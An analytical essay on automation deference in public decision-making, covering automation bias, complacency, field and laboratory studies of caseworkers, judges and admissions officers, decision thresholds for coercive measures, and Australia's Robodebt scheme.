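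Suppose two housing officers each approve an offer of help to Teresa, the hypothetical tenant with an arrears score of 71. One has read her payment history, phoned her and concluded that she needs help. The other looked only at the score before clicking "approve". The department's records of the two approvals look the same, but only the second officer deferred. Agreement with a system is weak evidence of deference, since a careful reviewer will often agree with a good system.

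The definition leaves open why the second officer skipped the file, and also whether he was wrong to.

### Bias, complacency, appreciation and reliance

Automation bias is a tendency in how people think, and it can affect someone who does make a finding. An officer might read Teresa's whole file and reach his own conclusion, but judge her two late payments more harshly because he saw the score first.

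Complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts and novices are both prone to it, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. An officer is complacent if he stops looking through unflagged files because the software usually catches the problems, even if he studies every flagged file carefully.

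Algorithm appreciation is a preference for a machine's advice over a person's. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Reviewers usually face that choice, so algorithm appreciation probably explains less of their deference than one might expect.

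People can defer to a system without trusting it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), trust shapes people's intention to rely on a system, but they may also rely on it to save time or avoid risk. The paper describes overreliance as typically unintentional, but deference can be deliberate. For example, an officer may forward a score he thinks is worthless because he wants to go home.

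People can also rely on a machine because it is better at a job and everyone has agreed to let it do that job. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, explains that the flight computer sets the best angle for clearing the deck, and that correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilots remain responsible and watch the launch closely, but they aren't deferring in the sense used here, because nobody expects them to judge the angle themselves.

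### Wrong advice and missing advice

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish two errors. A person makes an *error of commission* by following a system's wrong advice, and an *error of omission* by missing something because the system didn't flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, but they followed the aid on an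 average of 3.92 of the six.

The students who had the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also did slightly better overall than the students without it, so the aid was worth having despite the new errors it caused.

Skitka then ran three studies that put the automated and other information side by side, so that participants didn't have to go looking for either. The preference for the machine disappeared. She concluded that people in the flight experiment had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw. That is encouraging, because it is easier to move a gauge than to change what someone believes about it. (She also hoped that training would help, but the 2010 review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.)

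The two errors also occur in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on false alerts and missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no warning, although correct alerts greatly reduced their mistakes. The 2010 review attributes both errors to automation bias, while *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* links errors after wrong advice to automation bias and errors after missing advice to complacency.

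It is less clear how well these results apply to a score like Teresa's. A pilot can look at a gauge, but nobody can check in advance whether a tenant will pay her rent in October. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where people could in principle check the answer. Research on forecasts has more often discussed the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

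An organisation can also build omission into its procedure. Teresa's department asks officers to read only files with scores above 60. A tenant with a score of 40 who has just lost her job won't get a phone call, however alert the officer is, because her file never reaches him.

### Effort, authority and time

Checking an automated system's output takes effort, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Some people also assume the system's judgement is better than their own.

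A precise number can encourage that assumption. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* discusses software that tries to detect whether a pupil used AI to write an essay. It argues that a result such as "AI content: 87%" looks authoritative even to teachers who know that these detectors make mistakes. The teacher usually didn't see the pupil write the essay, so she has little evidence to check the number against.

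The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says that short deadlines and heavy workloads make automation bias more likely. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that some experiments found people depended more on automation when they were short of time, while others found they depended on it less.

### A caseworker without bias

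Time pressure can also cause deference without affecting anyone's thinking. Nadia, an invented caseworker, works in a council's benefits office, where software flags people who seem to have undeclared income. The office may stop someone's housing benefit only if a caseworker finds that the person did hide income.

Nadia knows that about one flag in three is wrong. She isn't lazy or impressed by computers, and she would happily overrule one.

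On Monday the software flags Teresa. Her employer paid her wages late, so two months' pay arrived in the same month, and the software treated this as a rise in income. Nadia sees the two payments and suspects that one was late.

Nadia has 50 claims to get through that day, or nine minutes for each. Teresa's payslips would settle the question, but the benefits system doesn't show them, and getting them from the employer would take half an hour. Confirming the flag takes one click, but to clear it Nadia must fill in a form and have her manager sign it. If she clears it and Teresa turns out to be hiding income, the auditors will find Nadia's name on the form. If she confirms it and it is wrong, the record will show that she followed the system, and it will be up to Teresa to appeal.

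Nadia clicks to accept the flag, though she thinks it is probably wrong and her reasoning about the evidence is sound. Teresa's benefit stops based on the software's conclusion because Nadia had no practical way to establish a different one.

The caseload and the missing payslips prevent her from making a proper finding, and the signature and the threat of blame would discourage her from acting on one if she did. She needs the payslips on her screen, fewer claims, and a manager who examines her confirmations as closely as her overrides. A course on automation bias would not remove any of these obstacles.

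Some of these conditions occur in real offices. Hindi's *Green* (2025) quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness, as saying that human overseers often have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule. At naviHealth, the pressure reportedly came from the target for matching nH Predict's forecasts. Ars Technica, citing documents obtained by the health news outlet STAT, reports that the company allowed case managers a margin of 3% in 2022 and later narrowed it to 1%. One case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork.

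*Denied by AI* (Online Journalism Awards), STAT's summary of its investigation, says the companies repeatedly described the algorithm as merely a guide. A manager could have fully believed this and still had good reason to match the forecast.

STAT's reporters Ross and Herman also describe a case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's forecast of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient named Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. This seems at odds with UnitedHealth's statement in court that its medical directors don't rely on the tool, but Walter had a different insurer. The director also said that Walter had recovered enough, so the record doesn't show how much the forecast mattered.

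People don't always defer to a score when overriding it requires a signature. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For the highest scores, they need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers still decided against investigating about a third of these reports. The researchers think it probably helped that the workers could consult the full records behind the score and had learned the job before the tool arrived, though they couldn't test this. Nadia faces the same kind of barrier, but she doesn't have such records.

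### The argument for deferring

Suppose the council hires more caseworkers and puts the payslips on Nadia's screen. It isn't obvious that she should now start overriding the software. One can argue that she shouldn't:

1. The office should get as many decisions right as it can.
2. The software is right more often than Nadia.
3. So when they disagree, the software is more likely to be right.
4. So Nadia makes the office less accurate whenever she overrides it.

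This is a strong argument, and the third step follows from the second. If the only possible answers are yes and no, exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so the software can be more accurate overall only if it is right in most disagreements.

The fourth step doesn't follow, because Nadia can choose which disagreements to act on. Suppose the software gets 800 of 1,000 claims right and Nadia, working alone, would get 700 right. They disagree on 300 claims, of which the software gets 200 right and Nadia gets 100. In 100 of these disagreements, Nadia has seen a document that wasn't in the software's input, and she is right in 60 of them.

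| What Nadia does | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows her own view | 700 |
| Always follows the software | 800 |
| Overrides only when she has seen such a document | 820 |

A reviewer who is worse than the software on average can still improve its results if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrides it.

Many people fail to tell good automated advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Participants responded correctly in about 62% to 67% of trials, depending on how the screen presented the advice, but would have reached 75% by accepting all of it. Richer displays improved the results only because people followed the advice more often, not because they got better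 at judging it. Rules that require human oversight assume that people can judge the advice they receive. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) says policymakers have left this assumption unexamined.

Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

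Researchers also disagree about what counts as relying on a system well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. By this standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system isn't relying on it appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that reliance should be judged by what a person could expect beforehand, not by whether the advice turned out to be right. On this view, deferring is appropriate when they can expect the system to do better than they would. That seems fairer to Nadia, who can't know in advance which flags are mistaken, but whether she should defer then depends on what she has reason to expect about the claim in front of her.

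### Where the argument fails

The software has to be accurate for the people Nadia is assessing. If the council tested it on tenants with monthly salaries, its success rate is weak evidence of how well it will assess fruit pickers, whose income jumps every summer. The software may give no sign of a problem. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable medical system may confidently give a wrong answer on an unfamiliar kind of case, which a busy clinician then doesn't question.

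Deferring to a score makes sense only if the score is accurate about the question the worker must answer. In Allegheny County, the score estimates the risk to a child, but the decision to investigate also depends on what the caller said, whether there was a recent investigation and what resources the agency has. A worker can accept that the score is right and still reasonably decide not to investigate.

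The argument also assumes that the reviewer has no relevant information that the software lacks. Teresa's payslips would make that assumption false, because they explain the payments that caused the flag. A feeling that Teresa sounds honest on the phone probably wouldn't be enough, and the experiments suggest that people often override good advice for reasons no better than that. If Nadia overrides the flag, she should be able to name the fact that the software is missing.

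An office can make this assumption true by keeping the payslips from Nadia. She then has nothing to add, and following the software may well be her most accurate option. The argument would justify her click, but not the office's decision to hide the payslips.

Finally, the first premise assumes that accuracy is the only aim. Some decisions legally or morally require a finding about the individual. Examples are Medicare coverage of a nursing stay and sentencing in Wisconsin, where the judge must give independent reasons however accurate the COMPAS score is.

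### A correct flag that nobody checked

Suppose the council buys much better software, and 98% of its flags are right. The software flags Viktor, who has worked for cash for six months and told nobody. Nadia confirms the flag without opening his file. If she had spent an hour on it, she would have reached the same conclusion. The council stops Viktor's benefit, which is the right decision.

Confirming flags that are right 98% of the time usually gives the correct answer, so it isn't very convincing to say that Nadia was just lucky.

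The council's rule lets the office stop someone's benefit only when a caseworker has made a finding about them, and nobody made one about Viktor. The form says that Nadia considered his claim, but she didn't. If he asks why his money stopped, she can tell him only that the system flagged him, and he can't dispute her reasons because she had none. If the cash had come from a friend repaying a loan, nobody would have asked him about it before stopping his benefit.

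A sceptic could reply that Viktor lost nothing he was entitled to keep, and that checking obvious cases takes time away from people like Teresa, whose flag is wrong. This objection is serious, and the council's rule may be a bad one. The council could change it, perhaps by letting the office suspend benefits on a flag alone and giving people a quick hearing afterwards. But it would have to propose the change openly, and tenants could object that 2% of flagged people would lose their rent money by mistake. When Nadia clicks through the flags, she puts the new rule into effect without anyone having proposed it.

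How much automation deference matters depends on what happens to the person being assessed. Teresa can ignore a phone call offering her a debt adviser, so the housing department probably doesn't owe her a finding first. If the arrears score is good enough for deciding whom to call, the department could reasonably drop the officer's review and just make the calls.

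## What experiments and field studies find about deference

Nadia is an invented example, so her case can't show how often real people accept a score in place of their own judgement. Psychologists first studied the question in flight simulators. Researchers still cite a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence of automation bias. In the flight experiment that Skitka described for NASA, students followed the computer's wrong advice about two-thirds of the time.

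Later researchers have studied judges, civil servants, child welfare workers and admissions officers, and have mostly found much less deference than the flight experiment suggests. The people and jobs were different, which probably explains some of the gap, but the studies also measured different things.

### What a 70% agreement rate means

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports a trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The judges may have made some of the same decisions without the tool, so this figure doesn't show how often it changed the outcome.

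The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Interpreting the 70% match rate requires knowing how often judges would have made the same decisions without the tool. If they would have matched its recommendations in 68 cases out of 100 without seeing them, showing them the recommendations added only two matches; if they would have matched in 40, it added 30. The review doesn't report how often judges' decisions matched the recommendations when they couldn't see them, so the 70% could reflect either a small effect or a large one.

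The trial offers a better test because the researchers randomly chose in which of 1,891 cases the judge would see the recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges made false positive and false negative errors about reoffending at similar rates with and without the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) also found that the recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate.

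The tool could have influenced judges despite the similar error rates, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found tentative signs that the tool made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

But the trial is good evidence that the judges did not copy the tool's recommendations wholesale. The tool alone made more errors than the judges alone, so copying it should have made the judges less accurate.

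### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested a score's influence more directly. They worked with a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in the round they studied. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10.

Applicants with higher scores were more likely to be admitted, at every level of the scale. This agreement alone doesn't show that the officers relied heavily on the software, because the researchers had trained it to predict admission from the university's past decisions. Its scores would probably match the officers' decisions even if the officers never looked at them.

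To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a second model in the same way but with an extra year of data. The two models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. If the officers were copying the scores, applicants should have done noticeably better when the officers saw the higher of their two scores.

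Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). There was also no consistent pattern among applicants whose two scores were far apart.

Still, 0.42 percentage points is larger than it sounds, because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The reported margin of error allows for anything from a slight reduction to an increase of about one percentage point, which would improve a typical applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment rules out officers simply copying the scores, but not a modest influence. It also can't show whether having scores changed how officers read the applications, since every application came with one.

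Even a clear influence would not prove deference. If a score prompts an officer to reread an essay she had skimmed, and the essay changes her mind, she has still made her own judgement. Deference is easier to recognise when the system is wrong and the reviewer has the means to notice the error.

### A glitch in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created this situation. The county's child welfare call workers see a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home or someone is to report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor can approve an exception.

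After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault made some of its inputs incorrectly appear as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what those scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores, a test that researchers could not ethically have set up on purpose.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Families who should have had a mandatory mark were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

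Overall, the workers' decisions matched the correct score, which they never saw, more closely than the score they were shown. Deference can't explain that match, which presumably arose because they were listening to the caller and reading the county records that the correct score was based on.

Staff did take the tool into account. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, but it selected them differently. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

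The study is imperfect evidence that people catch a system's mistakes. A rate of 57% is still well above the overall 45%, so a mistaken mark may have drawn some families into investigations they would otherwise have avoided. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, though, so these families were probably at higher risk than average anyway. Also, except at the top of the scale, workers treated cases with inflated scores much like those with correct ones.

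Also, a score was called "wrong" only because it differed from what the model should have shown, and even a correctly calculated score could be inaccurate about the child. But outcomes after the investigations suggest that the workers had good reasons for at least some of their decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the rest.

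It helped that the software was misreading records that the workers could open and read correctly themselves. If the records themselves had been wrong, checking them would have confirmed the mistake.

### Three Dutch experiments

The Allegheny workers knew their job and had the files. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) gave people in the Netherlands a simpler task. Participants imagined they were on a school board and chose which of three teachers' trial contracts not to renew.

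Participants saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from human consultants. In every version, the teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of the others had a bad one, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation.

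This table shows how many followed the score and let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In the first two experiments, the small differences between the columns could be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, by which they mean that participants didn't give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human expert's when faced with the same contrary evidence.

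About nine in ten participants also rejected the score, whatever its source. This is reassuring only if they were right to, and the experiments don't show whether people can tell when to override a score. The teachers were fictional, so nobody can say which one deserved to lose her job. The researchers had told everyone that the score was 95% accurate, so a participant who believed them might reasonably have followed it.

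They also made the score easy to override, because the written evaluation was right beside it, as in Skitka's side-by-side studies. Overriding is harder for a housing officer who has to open another file to find the contrary evidence.

### Whose low score people believe

The second and third Dutch experiments also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname in half the cases, and in the other half she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

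In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants of Dutch descent followed the score against El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The evidence for it is fairly weak, since the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. The algorithm doesn't seem to have increased the difference, most of which came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score, though there were too few of them to be sure that the source mattered.

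The pattern reversed among civil servants. 5.0% followed the score against El Amrani, compared with 8.3% when the teacher had a Dutch name. The experiment ran in February 2021, weeks after a scandal over discrimination and a risk algorithm at the Dutch tax authority had brought down the government. The researchers think the scandal made civil servants more alert to both problems, but acknowledge that participants, who answered through a government-linked panel, may instead have given answers they thought would look good.

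One result supports the first explanation, at least for the distrust of algorithms. The 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant difference between following the algorithm and following the experts.

Studies of real decisions also find that people override advice more for some groups than for others. A reform in Kentucky based default bail conditions on a risk score. Lee and colleagues describe a study which found that judges were more likely to impose harsher conditions than the default on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, another study they cite found that workers narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% to 9% by using their own judgement rather than following the tool alone.

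Neither pattern would show up in an overall rate of agreement or override. Staff who override 30% of flags might be correcting the software's mistakes, or they might be giving the benefit of the doubt only to people they find sympathetic.

### Cadets and civilians

Experiments can also record people's answers before they see the advice, so that a changed answer shows that the advice influenced them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to make it resemble the cadets.

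Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. Three features, such as the shape of the wing tips, distinguished the two sides' aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

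In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. These figures understate how easily people were misled, because they include rounds in which the AI gave correct advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about twice as high, at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI. The cadets still switched to a wrong answer about half as often as the public.

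The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may have been sensible. However, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for the other differences. The public survey also took place in 2022, three years before the cadet survey, and attitudes to AI may have changed in between.

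Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made little difference to members of the public. Neither group was much more willing to change their answers for an AI than for a human analyst, which fits the Dutch results.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. If so, the study counted some agreement with the AI as aversion. A careless reading of the judges' 70% makes a similar mistake by counting agreement as deference.

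### Judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. The tool estimates the risk that an offender will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. When the estimate is low or high, it displays a small box labeled "Additional Information", which suggests that the judge should order a report on the offender before sentencing.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people, including 15 criminal court judges, about Pennsylvania's sentence risk assessment tool. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The state sentencing commission's own early analysis also found that the tool had made no difference to sentences.

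Pruss attributes the tool's failure to the organisation around it. Counties already had their own habits about when to order reports. After years of public criticism, the commission had also removed the more controversial features, including a detailed display of the offender's risk, so the judges saw very little. Information about the tool also reached them poorly. Pruss argues that the usual explanation, that judges distrusted algorithms or feared for their independence, doesn't fit because even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool.

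Only 17% of the judges she approached took part, but she thinks those who did probably knew more about such tools than the average judge, which makes their lack of interest more striking.

Judges can agree with the tool without deferring to it. If a county's judges ordered a report on everybody they sentenced, they would comply with the tool every time it recommended getting more information, even if none of them had ever read the box.

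Other research on courts also finds that algorithms have fairly little influence. In one laboratory study covered by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their predictions about reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on these tools, though they warn that good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all of them American.

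Judges who ignore a well-designed algorithm can lose its benefits. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which the review also discusses, estimated that following such an algorithm's recommendations on release before trial could have reduced crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. A judge who avoids deference by never looking at the score also isn't checking it.

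### What raises or lowers deference

The best-supported influence on deference is whether the reviewer can easily see evidence against the system. In Allegheny County the workers had the call and the records, and in the Dutch experiments the evaluation was on the same page. Only Skitka's studies changed how the evidence was displayed, so the other results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Reviewers who can see the evidence may still not use it well. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

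Trained people did well in several of these studies, but professional status is a poor guide to who will do well. In a study of 62 judges, some made better bail decisions than an algorithm would have, while others did worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The worse ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. The useful skill seems to be knowing which extra facts matter, and even an experienced judge may confidently use the wrong ones.

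None of these studies compared similar decisions with higher and lower stakes. Deference was low among people making serious decisions about children and defendants, but they also tended to have experience and access to the case files. It also matters who has something to lose. A nursing-home patient has a great deal to lose if her insurer stops paying, but a case manager who can lose her job for departing from a forecast still has a strong reason to follow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making people answer for their decisions reduces automation bias. That should help when people have to answer for the quality of a decision, but it could increase deference when they have to answer only for departing from the score.

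These studies add little to the mixed evidence on time pressure. The cadets and civilians faced short deadlines throughout, so comparing them doesn't show what effect more time would have had. None of the field studies varied the number of cases a worker had to handle.

People may check a system less as it becomes more reliable. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Staff at a council whose software has been right for months may therefore be least prepared for an error. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials get used to algorithms that perform well. Virginia's judges deferred less over time, but their tool had not produced the improvement in public safety its designers hoped for.

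### From the laboratory to the office

The Dutch participants each made one decision, about fictional people, and could reject the score without explaining why. Nadia deferred because of her caseload, her paperwork and her fear of blame, and the participants faced nothing equivalent. The finding of no automation bias therefore can't show that an office like hers is safe.

Flight simulator experiments, by contrast, may overstate how much caseworkers defer to automation. They give students equipment that usually works and several things to do at once, which encourages them to stop checking. A caseworker with one file open and enough time to read it may do considerably better than those students.

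The field studies are more realistic, but they cover a particular kind of workplace. The university's leaders collaborated on the admissions experiment, and Allegheny County was unusually open about the fault in its scoring tool. Both organisations told staff to treat the score as one consideration among several, and the admissions officers could disagree with it freely. None of these studies took place in an organisation that punished staff for departing from a forecast, as naviHealth allegedly did with nH Predict. Such organisations are less likely to invite researchers in. The low rates of deference in the published studies may therefore be typical of well-run offices but much lower than the rates in others.

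An office can test its own caseworkers instead of relying on studies of other people's staff. It could hide the score for a random sample of files, ask caseworkers for a decision and their reasons, and only then show them what the software recommended. If they agreed with the software as often as when they saw its recommendation first, the office would know that copying didn't explain its high agreement rate. If agreement fell sharply, the office could reopen the files on which caseworkers and the software disagreed and find out which was right. The test would take some staff time, and collecting a sample that includes a fair number of the software's mistakes could take months if the software is usually right.

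## From a flag to overbroad coercion

*Overbroad coercion* means compulsory measures that are applied to people their justification doesn't cover, or that are more severe than it supports. For example, a court might jail someone who was never going to run away, or a tax office might reclaim €10,000 from a parent who owes €400. If a housing officer copies every arrears score without opening the file, some tenants get a phone call they didn't need, or some lose their homes if the score leads to eviction instead.

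One can argue that assessments without an enforced scope limit tend to end this way:

1. The system's output includes errors that were tolerable for its first use.
2. An organisation attaches a heavier measure to the same output.
3. The official accepts the output without making the individual finding that the measure requires.
4. The person affected can't correct a mistake in time.
5. So the measure reaches people whom its justification doesn't cover.

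Mission creep usually explains why a flag leads to a harsher measure, and automation deference explains why nobody makes the finding needed to justify that measure. Context collapse contributes to both, because someone who doesn't know what a flag meant in its original setting can't know how often it was wrong there. The software doesn't have to be bad for this to happen. It may work just as well when its flags lead to evictions as when they led to phone calls.

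### How sure an official has to be

A little decision theory explains why one measure can tolerate errors that another can't. Let C1 be the cost of acting wrongly, against someone who lacks the trait, and C2 the cost of wrongly leaving alone someone who has it. If *p* is the probability that the person has the trait, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is the better choice when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as

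*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The fraction on the right is the *action threshold*.

Suppose an unnecessary offer of help does 1 unit of harm and a missed chance to help does 4. The threshold is 1/5, so the department should make the offer to anyone whose probability is above 20%. If a court is deciding whom to detain, and a wrongful detention does 9 units of harm while a mistaken release does 1, the threshold is 90%. These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms.

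In the earlier example, 67% of the flags from the city's arrears tool were correct. The table shows the total cost of treating 100 flagged people the same way, assuming that flags for detention are correct just as often.

| | Act on all 100 | Leave all 100 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of help | 33 × 1 = 33 | 67 × 4 = 268 |
| Detention | 33 × 9 = 297 | 67 × 1 = 67 |

The flag is easily good enough for the offer and nowhere near good enough for detention.

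Lawyers have long reasoned in a similar way. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, then punishment is justified only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

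A heavier measure may also prevent a heavier harm, though, so its threshold isn't automatically higher. If a mistaken release counts as a harm of 81 because the released man may kill somebody, the threshold for detention falls to 9/(9 + 81), or 10%, and a 67% flag exceeds it. People who favour detention often argue like this, and the arithmetic is sound.

But the probability and the harm must then refer to the same event. Angwin and colleagues found that 61% of the people in Broward County whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years, but that figure includes offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. For violent crime, the equivalent figure was the 20% mentioned earlier. Combining the 61% with the harm of a murder makes detention look far better justified than it is.

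The formula also counts the full harm of not acting, which makes sense only if acting would have prevented that harm. And it leaves out any legal requirement to prove something about the individual, which applies regardless of the estimated harms.

An official can use an individual finding to work out how much more evidence detention would require. The flag gives a 67% probability that the person has the trait, or odds of 2 to 1, while the threshold for detention is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. To reach that threshold, the official needs further evidence that is at least four and a half times as likely to turn up if the person has the trait as if she doesn't. Without it, the official has to leave her alone or choose a milder measure.

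Giving people a chance to answer before they are detained can also raise the share of flags that are correct. Proof offered after detention begins can only shorten it. If 26 of the 33 wrongly flagged people could prove the mistake beforehand, 67 of the remaining 74 flags would be correct, which is just above 90%.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to try to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023.

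Before the scheme, according to the commission's overview (reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023), the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the figures still didn't match, required the employer to supply details. Many discrepancies have innocent explanations, but a false alarm led to little more than wasted time for the officer and an awkward conversation.

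Robodebt treated the discrepancy itself as grounds for a debt. A hypothetical worker, Maya, earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. She truthfully declares no income for those six months. Her employer reports only a total for the financial year. The software divides that total by 26 fortnights, so Maya appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she declared nothing.

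Australian law sets the benefit by what a person actually earns in a fortnight, so Maya owes nothing. The department would still have asked her to go online and explain the difference. It would raise a debt if she didn't answer, or if she truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year. It didn't warn people that it would use their confirmation in this way. It could also add a 10% penalty.

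This was a much heavier measure than a review, and it reached many more people. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

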